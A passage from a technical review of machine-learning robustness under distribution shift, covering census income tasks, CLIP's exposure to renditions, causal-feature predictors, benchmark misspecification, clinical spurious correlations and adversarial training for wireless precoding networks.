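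Labeled target data can help developers choose between trained models. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues tried four ways of choosing each method's settings. Three used only source data (average accuracy, accuracy on the worst subgroup, and the smallest difference in accuracy between subgroups) and gave similar results. The fourth, accuracy on a target validation set, substantially improved both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles. DRO's sensitivity to its settings is a weakness when the developer has to guess them, but it also means that tuning on a small target sample can help more.

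Labels from the target population are more useful if they come from people for whom the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed. To find such people, Liu and colleagues fitted one model of income to data from California and one to data from Puerto Rico, giving more weight to inputs common to both places. They then fitted a shallow decision tree to the difference between the models' predictions. The tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding labelled data from 250 Puerto Ricans in this group to the training data raised accuracy more than adding data from 250 chosen at random, for ordinary methods from logistic regression to XGBoost.

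The same analysis suggested which variable was missing. These jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added command of English to the inputs. This cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1 and improved target accuracy for all 22 methods, a larger and more consistent gain than any change of method had produced. But it made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota. A variable that explains one shift may be irrelevant to another, and Liu and colleagues needed target labels and a guess about the local economy to find this one.

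Zeng and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply some of the missing background. They wrote each census record as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network then learned to predict the label from the embedding. They compared this approach with others, including five kinds of DRO, on three census tasks. They trained each method on 20,000 source examples, unless it was limited to a smaller prompt, and chose its settings using 32 labelled target examples.

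The embeddings alone helped on two of the three tasks. Compared with the same kind of network trained on the original tabular data, the network with embeddings had an average $F_1$ score 2.4 points higher for income and 9.9 points higher for change of address, but lower for public insurance, on the 500 pairs of states with the largest $Y\mid X$ shifts. Zeng and colleagues then continued training the small network on another 32 labelled target examples. The table shows how often the embedding network was the best method, counting only pairs where the winner led by more than a point.

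| Task | Embeddings only | Embeddings and 32 more target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The extra labels helped most where the shift was largest. For public insurance, they added 5.4 points of $F_1$ on the 500 hardest pairs but only 1.2 points on average over all 2,550. On the hardest pairs, they moved the network from behind XGBoost to 2.2 points ahead, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because the network had 64 target labels in all and XGBoost had 32. A fairer test compared two ways of using 64 labels with the embedding network. On two tasks, using half of them for further training did clearly better than using all of them to choose settings, but for income it did only slightly better.

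Updating all the network's parameters and updating only a small added set gave similar results. Adding an embedding of each state's economy, taken from Wikipedia, helped less reliably. It improved the adapted network on public insurance by 1.4 points on average but made it worse on change of address. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that the embedding brings in general knowledge that makes the relation between features and label more similar across states, which would lower the best joint error in the Ben-David bound. They did not measure that term.

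Other researchers are trying to make pretrained tabular models robust without target data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) combines the two forms of DRO described earlier. One version sorts the training examples of each class into clusters, which stand in for unknown groups. Each update then shifts the features to raise the loss, and it gives more weight to clusters with high losses. This addresses a change in the mix of groups, but handling a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ within a group would still require labels or new variables.

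### Pretrained image models and the domains they have already seen

For images, the most visible gains in robustness have come from more training data rather than new objectives. Networks trained on the photographs of ImageNet did badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on pictures and captions from the web, did far better on them. The web is full of sketches and paintings, so these domains may not have been new to CLIP, although many researchers took its results as evidence that it could generalise to new domains.

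Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test pictures from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, objected that this leaves other pictures from the same domain in the training data. A model can still train on thousands of pencil drawings, even if it never sees the ones in the test. They found that the filtered training set still contained at least 11 million renditions, their term for drawings, paintings, clip art and similar pictures.

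To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 web pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on some of the labelled web pictures. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of accepted pictures were classified correctly. From 200 million pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images, the classifiers selected 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of the LAION pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

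They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures that differed in their share of renditions. The table gives accuracy on test sets from which they had removed pictures from the wrong domain.

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

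Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural pictures was slightly higher than with the random sample. The original test sets understated the drop because some contained many natural photographs. On those sets, the model trained only on natural pictures scored 22.0% on renditions, compared with 17.8% on the revised versions.

The same problem affects the interpretation of DomainBed's results. Its networks for the natural domains started from one already trained on photographs. On PACS, ERM reached 97.8% accuracy when photographs were the "unseen" domain, compared with 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. Photographs may be easier to classify, but the network had also seen photographs before.

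Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain generalisation remains unsolved even with very large data sets. Their models are small by current standards and their largest training set had 57 million pictures, so applying the conclusion to the largest models is an extrapolation. It has some support, because the relative loss on renditions hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training pictures. They also tested only one kind of domain change. A developer who needs a model for sketches benefits from the sketches already on the web. The result matters more for targets that the web covers poorly, such as images from a new medical scanner, where a good score on ImageNet's sketches is little guide to performance.

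Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, although a small number of renditions still helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly argued in 2020 that someone who wants to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

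## Whether causal predictors carry over to new domains

IRM and related methods have to identify the stable features from data, so their poor results on natural shifts could mean that they failed to find those features, not that the causal idea is wrong. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) avoided this problem by choosing the causal features by hand. Across 16 prediction tasks, they found no case in which a model restricted to causal features did better in a new domain than a model that used every feature.

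### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

The tasks are to classify tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift. For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, then sorted the features by their relation to the outcome. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The arguably causal set contains these features, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome or that both affect it and are affected by it. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

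One task is to predict whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. The data contain 25 features.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, health insurance |
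| None of these | 2 | |

Obesity is only arguably causal because, although it raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because people with diabetes have a reason to insure themselves against the cost of treatment. The strict causal sets are small in most tasks, and for two tasks based on intensive-care records they contain 5 of 7,491 features.

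Nastl and Hardt then trained boosted trees, neural networks, DRO and domain-generalisation methods on each feature set, with 50 tuning trials per method. They chose the best models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, so they generally didn't use target data to choose. They also included the best results from TableShift, which gave the full feature set a slight advantage. The main study involved about 42,000 models.

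In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to error bars. The arguably causal set likewise did at least as well as the strict causal set in all 16. The error bars matter because some of the differences are tiny. For diabetes, all the plotted out-of-domain accuracies lie within about one percentage point of each other, including that of a model that always gives the same answer.

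The causal models usually lost no less accuracy than the full models when moved to a new domain. A smaller drop could still have made them useful. In seven tasks, the full model's accuracy dropped significantly less than the causal model's. The causal model had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and only because it predicted the majority outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models based on strict causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome.

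In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This was surprising because, on their own, the anti-causal features were no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Automated causal methods did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned features in only one of six tasks. Another search algorithm picked weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

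Some features must have been sorted wrongly, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to see how much that mattered. They removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal prediction.

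Nastl and Hardt see their results as consistent with the theory. They think real tabular data rarely meet the assumptions behind the minimax guarantee for causal predictors, such as a fixed mechanism for the label. They point out that social scientists do not expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes, for example, may improve results in Tennessee but do much less in California. Mild shifts also favour the full model, as in the earlier worked example. And if domains differ only by covariate shift, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all of them, so a flexible model gains nothing by ignoring features.

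They put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods to find real data sets where these methods succeed. They mention a few candidates, including hospital mortality after a change of clinical information system. Another is image classification, where *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) reports better average and worst-domain accuracy than competing methods.

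### Hidden confounders as the explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounders that are distributed differently in each environment. Even a true cause can then have an unstable relation to the label, so restricting a model to causes adds little stability and may remove other features that carry information about the confounder, $U$. Command of English seems to have been such a confounder for the Californian income model in WhyShift.

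Their formal argument uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $E$ be the environment, $Z$ the features a model has learned and $\hat Y$ its prediction. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(Z;Y\mid E)+I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid Z)-I(Z;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

The first term on the right measures how informative the features are within environments. The second measures the change in the label's frequency between environments, the third measures concept shift, and the last measures information in the features that the prediction fails to use. Reddy and colleagues argue that the second and third terms cancel under hidden confounding, provided the features are all causes or all effects of the label. In that case, a model should learn the relation specific to each environment, and an invariant relation alone is not enough.

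However, the cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose that $X=U+N_1$ and $Y=X-U+N_2$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent noise. Then $Y=N_1+N_2$, which has the same distribution in every environment, so $I(Y;E)=0$. But the best prediction for a given $X$ changes with the average of $U$, so there is concept shift and nothing to cancel it. Even a developer who knows the right relation for every training environment must also know which one applies to the target.

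In this example, the average of $X$ in the target would reveal it. Reddy and colleagues use the same idea in the simulation mentioned earlier, where pooling the data gave a line with the wrong slope. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles, corrects the slope, and adding a feature that depends on $U$ reduces the error further. But computing these statistics for a new environment requires a batch of its inputs, so using them is a form of domain adaptation.

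They also ran five methods on TableShift tasks with Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. The table gives average accuracy over five random choices of settings.

| Method | In domain, all features | Out of domain, causal | Out of domain, arguably causal | Out of domain, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
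| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For XGBoost, almost all the improvement comes from widening the strict causal set to the arguably causal one. The remaining features add only 0.3 points, and for three of the other methods they slightly lower out-of-domain accuracy. So the evidence against using only the few certain causes is much stronger than the evidence for using every feature. The comparison between methods is less informative, because random settings particularly hurt IRM and risk extrapolation, which depend heavily on the size of their penalty.

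To show that hidden confounding is common, Reddy and colleagues estimated several kinds of shift on eight tasks and found all of them in every task. For seven tasks, their estimate of the concept shift $I(Y;E\mid X)$ is between 1.88 and 2.13. A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit of information (0.69 in natural units), so these estimates cannot be right. Even with correct estimates, finding every kind of shift at once would not prove that a confounder was responsible. For example, states differ in their populations and in their eligibility rules for food stamps, and these differences could produce the same pattern without any variable that affects both.

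Hidden confounding is still a plausible explanation, since few tabular datasets include every relevant variable. But nobody has recorded the proposed confounders, so these experiments cannot distinguish hidden confounding from a change in the mechanism that generates the label.

### Unstable causes and stable associations

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks where causal models were furthest behind. Nastl and Hardt's appendix shows how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains. This relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulties with memory or sight for insurance. It barely changed for many of the non-causal features,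 so a model with all the features could rely on stable associations that the causal model could not use.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were either wrongly classified or confounded by something unrecorded. But the appendix measures one feature at a time, so a third possibility is that the distribution of another recorded cause shifted. The theory implies a stable relation only between the label and all its causes *together*. If $Y=X_1+X_2$ and the average of $X_2$ rises, the relation between $Y$ and $X_1$ changes even though the mechanism is the same and the table contains both causes. The plots help explain why the full models did well, but they do not prove that the causal mechanisms changed.

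Machlanski and colleagues also simulated the case in which causal features should win. They generated the label as

$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ contains the others. They trained linear models at $s=1$. The full model was better when $s$ stayed at 1, and the model with only $x$ was better when $s$ changed to $-1$. If $x$ and the features in $r$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and both $b$ and the noise variance are 1 in size, the errors are 1 for the full model and 2 for the causal one at $s=1$. At $s=-1$ they are 5 and 2. The full model stays ahead until $s$ falls below one half.

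The equation puts $r$ among the inputs that generate the label, so calling $r$ non-causal is odd. The simulation is really about stable and unstable features, and a developer needs to know which are which. Machlanski and colleagues criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before choosing the features, but such a check requires labels from several domains and cannot rule out a change in the next domain.

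### Accuracy on the line and the choice of benchmark

A further objection is that the benchmarks themselves contain too few harmful shifts. It starts from accuracy on the line, the observation that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. John Miller and colleagues named the pattern in 2021, and according to *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, it often holds across network architectures and settings. In the usual formal definition, there are constants $a$ and $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ under consideration satisfies

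$$\big|\operatorname{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))-a\,\operatorname{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon.$$

The probit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If $a$ is positive and $\epsilon$ is small, the models lie close to a rising line.

Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks do not test for them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlation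 must reverse in the target or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

In the earlier worked example, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ with strength $s$. The table gives the squared error of three models that put different weights on $X_2$ and the remaining weight on $X_1$.

| Weight on $X_2$ | Source, $s=1$ | Target, $s=0.8$ | Target, $s=0$ | Target, $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
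| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 3.50 |

At $s=0.8$ the models keep their order, so models that rely on the spurious feature would score better on a benchmark with this shift. At $s=0$ and $s=-1$ the order reverses. Relying on the feature therefore does harm even at $s=0$, where it has become noise but does not point the wrong way.

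Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading data sets and found that most showed accuracy on the line and so failed the test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these included many of the image data sets in DomainBed and WILDS. Only a few data sets passed, and the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more. Stanford HAI adds that the researchers found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

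A benchmark with a mild shift can fairly be called "misspecified" if it is meant to measure reliance on spurious features. It may still be adequate for predicting how a model will do in an ordinary new hospital or state, and for that purpose the full model is the better choice. The audit does not show how often harmful reversals occur in deployment. Selecting benchmarks because accuracy on the line fails would not show this either, since it favors cases in which ordinary training does badly.

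Some of these cases are important, even if they are rare. Stanford HAI describes a network that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients in the X-rays already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A network that relies on the tube may do well on average but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### Reversing a correlation in clinical data

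Even if benchmarks with harmful reversals are the right test, invariant methods might not pass it. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, built such reversals into the records of 30,680 American intensive-care patients. They trained models on patients from three regions to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, validated them on patients from hospitals with no recorded region, and tested them on patients from the South.

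In one experiment they added a feature that was a copy of the outcome with some of the values flipped. The feature was wrong for 90% of patients in the test region. In the training regions it was wrong for 10%, 30% or 50% of patients on average, and the error rate differed by 10 points from one region to the next. When the average was 10%, the feature matched the outcome perfectly in one training region. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a patient who died received a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

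| Average share of wrong values in training | ERM, chosen on training regions | IRM, chosen on training regions | ERM, chosen on validation set | IRM, chosen on validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

ERM scored about 0.87 without the added feature, so a model that ignored the feature would score roughly the same. Invariant methods clearly improved on ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they fell far short of 0.87. With settings chosen on the training regions, the best of the seven alternatives to ERM reached 0.40 in the first row.

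Choosing the settings on the validation set, where the added feature was right only half the time, raised ERM's score from 0.31 to 0.68, a bigger gain than any change of method produced. It required labelled data from patients for whom the misleading feature no longer worked, which a developer may not have.

Zhang and colleagues also added outcome-dependent noise to patients' recorded weight and reversed the noise's direction in the test region. With settings chosen on the training regions, ERM scored between 0.21 and 0.56, depending on how strong and varied the correlation was in training. The alternatives did better when the training regions differed more from one another. On the original data, where outcomes for southern patients were no harder to predict than for the rest, strong invariance penalties lowered accuracy.

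These experiments deliberately include the required harmful reversal, so they give less reason to hope that existing invariant methods would succeed on better benchmarks. However, they cover only one prediction task and methods from 2021 or earlier, and the added features are cruder than most real shortcuts. A benchmark without reversals can hide the weakness of ERM, but this does not imply that IRM would correct it.

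### Subsets on which better models do worse

A harmful reversal might also affect only some patients and disappear in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets with such reversals. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set, recorded which target examples each model got right, and looked for examples that the best models on the source data got wrong most often.

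Their method, OODSelect, chooses a subset of fixed size $S$. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the subset includes example $j$ and 0 otherwise. The method solves

$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}^{\,s}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j s_j=S,$$

where the correlation is across models and uses probit-transformed accuracies. Trying every subset is impossible, so the algorithm lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, penalises departures from the chosen size and follows the gradient. It uses 60% of the models to find the subset and 20% to choose the settings, then measures the correlation on the other 20%.

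The table lists the largest subsets for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of $-0.3$ or lower.

| Data set | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormal finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
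| Terra Incognita wildlife | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.85 over all target images but $-0.46$ on the 55,000 selected ones. For CivilComments, it was 0.98 overall and $-0.96$ on the selected subset. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets of any substantial size.

A subset found in this way is weak evidence of a spurious feature, because leaving out some patients can reverse the ranking of two models even when their errors are random. Suppose that, of 100 patients, both models are correct for 55, only the first is correct for 25, only the second is correct for 15, and neither is correct for 5. The first model's accuracy is then 80% and the second's is 70%. If we leave out the 25 patients for whom only the first model is correct, its accuracy falls to 73% and the second's rises to 93%.

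Testing on held-out models removes much of this concern. If the errors were random, a subset chosen because one set of models did poorly on it would not also be hard for another set. The pattern also held when the two sets had different architectures, such as residual networks and transformers, although its strength changed. The models evidently share some systematic tendency that raises accuracy on the source and lowers it on these examples.

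That tendency need not be a spurious feature, because some labels may be wrong. A better model is more likely to give the true answer to a mislabelled example, and the benchmark counts that answer as a mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues checked for general difficulty by selecting the examples that models most often got wrong, and the correlation on those examples was usually close to zero. This check doesn't rule out mislabelled examples that weak models get "right" and strong models get "wrong", which the search would favour.

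The held-out models were also tested on the same selected examples, so the experiment does not establish that new patients would show the pattern. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations do not establish this, because a correlation of $-0.46$ describes a tendency across many models and does not mean that the best model on the source does worst on the subset.

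A hospital would need to recognise the affected patients in advance. The medical records give some clues. In the X-ray data, the label "Pleural Other" was more common in the subset than in the full target set (68% against 61%), while "No Finding" was about equally common (39% and 38%). For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected pictures apart. The models' descriptions included motion blur, frost and extreme close-ups, but were too inconsistent to define a group.

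## Wireless systems when the channel changes

A wireless channel is everything that happens to a radio signal between the transmitting and the receiving antenna. For a narrow band of frequencies, one complex number per pair of antennas describes it, giving the change in the signal's strength and phase. With several antennas on each side, these numbers form a matrix $H$, and a transmitted signal $s$ arrives as

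$$x=Hs+v,$$

where $v$ is noise.

The surroundings determine how these numbers are distributed. Walls, vehicles and trees scatter the signal, so the receiver picks up many copies that have travelled different distances. If no copy dominates, their sum follows a bell curve, and the channel has Rayleigh fading. A clear line of sight adds one strong, regular component, which gives Rician fading. The Rician factor $\kappa$ is the power of the direct path divided by the power of the scattered paths. Antennas close together receive nearly the same mixture of copies, so their channels are correlated.

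Movement changes the lengths of the paths that copies of the signal take to the receiver. At 3.5 GHz the wavelength is 8.6 cm, so moving a few centimetres is enough to change how the copies add up. A training set of Rayleigh channels already contains plenty of such variation, so this is not yet a distribution shift. The distribution itself changes when, for example, a user turns a corner and comes into view of the base station. Liu and Yang cite measurements suggesting that channel statistics can change within tens of seconds.

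Engineers have trained neural networks for several tasks that depend on the channel. In channel estimation, a network infers $H$ from pilots, signals known to the receiver in advance. In feedback, the phone compresses its estimate and sends it to the base station, which reconstructs it. In precoding, a network turns the channel into instructions for the base station's antennas. Akrout, Feriani and colleagues note in *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) that a neural network can always beat the linear channel estimator that the industry regards as one of the most robust, but only if the same known channel model generates the training and test data. Accuracy falls appreciably when one dataset comes from a Rayleigh channel and the other from a Rician channel, or when one channel has many scattered paths and the other only a few.

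### Why Rayleigh training fails for crowded users

The precoding networks described at the start of this report served four users from a base station with 16 antennas, so each user's channel is a list of 16 complex numbers. Precoding is easy when the four lists are very different, because a signal aimed at one user barely reaches the others. When two lists are similar, the precoder has to exploit the small differences between them.

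Under Rayleigh fading, users' channels are independent. The similarity between two channels (the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their vectors) is typically about 0.25, and the probability that it is at least $c$ is $(1-c^2)^{15}$. The 100,000 training samples contain 600,000 pairs of users, so about $600{,}000(1-c^2)^{15}$ pairs should be at least as similar as a given correlation $c$. The table compares these numbers with the data rates of two graph neural networks after ordinary training, as percentages of the numerical algorithm's rate.

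| Correlation between users in the test | Expected training pairs at least this similar | Recursive network | Three-dimensional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 325,000 | 100.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.4 | 44,000 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| 0.6 | 740 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 72.6% | 79.2% |

The rates fall as relevant training examples become scarcer. A Rayleigh channel can take any value, so the source covers the target in theory, but the training set probably doesn't contain even one pair of users with a similarity of 0.8, let alone four users who all resemble one another. Importance weighting would then have no relevant examples to upweight.

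Rician channels cause similar trouble. When the direct path dominates, a user's direction largely determines the channel, so two users in nearly the same direction have nearly the same channel. The channel's values also follow a regular pattern from one antenna to the next, which is very rare under Rayleigh fading.

### Maximising the gap to the optimum

Liu and Yang wanted to improve performance on such channels without training on any of them. They started from Wasserstein DRO but switched to adversarial training because it is easier to carry out. Both methods need to measure how badly the network does on a changed input, and the cost itself, though the obvious measure, works poorly here.

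Suppose the best possible data rate is 2 on one channel and 10 on another, and the network achieves 1.9 on the first and 7 on the second. The loss is the negative of the rate, so a plain worst-case search selects the first channel. But that channel is weak, and training on it could raise the rate by at most 0.1, while the network falls 3 short of the best possible rate on the second. This problem does not arise in the same way in supervised learning, because a perfect prediction has zero loss whatever the input.

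They therefore search for the channel with the largest gap to the optimum. Let $h$ be a training channel, $f(h)$ the network's precoder, $f^*(h)$ the best precoder and $F$ the cost. The adversarial example is

$$\tilde h=\arg\max_{\|h'-h\|\le\varepsilon}\big[F(h',f(h'))-F(h',f^*(h'))\big].$$

To find it, the algorithm needs the gradient of the gap. The gradient of the first term follows from the chain rule:

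$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}.$$

The second term seems to require the unknown best precoder. However, the envelope theorem, a standard result in economics, gives the gradient of an optimal value without a formula for the optimal decision:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial h}.$$

Here each constraint $G_i\le0$ guarantees one user a minimum data rate, and its multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how much that guarantee costs. Subtracting removes the shared term, and a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the steepest direction gives

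$$\tilde h=h+\varepsilon\,\frac{d}{\|d\|},\qquad d=\frac{\partial F}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial h}.$$

A second network estimates the multipliers, and the algorithm uses the first network's output in place of the best precoder when it evaluates these derivatives. This substitution is reasonable on the original training channels, where the first network is already close to optimal, but less so after several steps away from them.

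The network first goes through 50 passes of ordinary training. Each batch of channels then gets one ordinary update and five adversarial ones. Each adversarial update moves the channels further by 5/64 of their length, then trains the network on the moved versions. The small steps keep the linear approximation accurate, and five in a row move the channels well beyond the training data. The adversarial phase takes six times as much computation as ordinary training, but the finished network runs as fast as before. It takes 15 milliseconds per channel on a processor that needs 5.5 seconds for the numerical algorithm.

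### Gains on simulated channels

Liu and Yang trained three kinds of network on the 100,000 Rayleigh samples and tested them on 2,000 samples from each of several other channel models. These were Rician channels, correlated channels, sparse channels with two to five paths, and urban channel models published by 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards. The table gives some of the average data rates, again as a percentage of the numerical algorithm's. A sample counts as zero if any user gets less than the guaranteed rate, except on the 3GPP channels.

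| Network | Test channel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive graph | Antenna correlation 0.2 | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Recursive graph | Antenna correlation 0.6 | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| Recursive graph | 3GPP large urban cell, no line of sight | 95.0% | 111.3% |
| Three-dimensional graph | User correlation 0.2 | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Three-dimensional graph | User correlation 0.8 | 79.2% | 93.0% |
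| Three-dimensional graph | Antenna correlation 0.8 | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| Convolutional | Antenna correlation 0.2 | 82.6% | 92.8% |
| Convolutional | 3GPP small urban cell, no line of sight | 69.4% | 77.3% |
| Convolutional | 3GPP small urban cell, line of sight | 74.2% | 82.7% |

On correlated channels, the method helped the two graph networks most where ordinary training failed. At low correlation there was little to gain, and the recursive network did marginally worse. On Rician channels with $\kappa=10$ (10 dB), adversarial training raised the recursive network's rate by 4.7%, and the share of samples that broke a guarantee fell by 4.9%. Even when the direct path was 100 times as strong as the scattered ones, the adversarially trained graph networks achieved about 85% of the numerical algorithm's rate. Two standard forms of adversarial training, designed for supervised learning, were barely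 better than ordinary training under strong Rician fading and worse on channels close to Rayleigh.

The convolutional network improved by at least 10 points at every level of correlation, including levels that hardly differ from the training data. Liu and Yang attribute this to reduced overfitting, so only part of the gain comes from protection against shift. The type of network also mattered a great deal. At a user correlation of 0.8, the three-dimensional graph network reached 79.2% with ordinary training, close to the 80.2% that the convolutional network reached with adversarial training.

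The score of 111.3% is possible because the benchmark is a numerical algorithm that does not always find the best precoder. A network that scores near 100% may therefore still be far from the optimum.

All of these results come from simulation, and Liu and Yang leave tests on measured channels to future work. Every test channel came from a published formula, so a developer could instead use ordinary training on a mixture of channels generated from the same formulas. Liu and Yang do not compare this alternative with adversarial training on Rayleigh channels. Adversarial training has the advantage of not requiring a list of expected channels, which matters most when a real site resembles none of the formulas.

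### Robust combining at the receiver

Ambiguity sets have a longer history in receivers, where much of the processing is linear and the worst case often has a formula. A receiver with several antennas combines their outputs to recover the transmitted signal. The best linear combiner depends on how the received and transmitted signals vary together, which the receiver must estimate from a limited number of pilots. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robust methods for this and other wireless tasks. One of its examples comes from *Distributionally Robust Receive Combining* (Wang, Dai and Li, 2024), which shows that diagonal loading, an established engineering technique, is a form of DRO.

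A short derivation shows why. Stack $x$ and $s$ into one vector, and let $R$ be the matrix of average products of its entries. A combiner $W$ estimates $s$ as $Wx$, with the mean squared error

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big([W,\,-I]\,R\,[W,\,-I]^{\mathsf H}\big),$$

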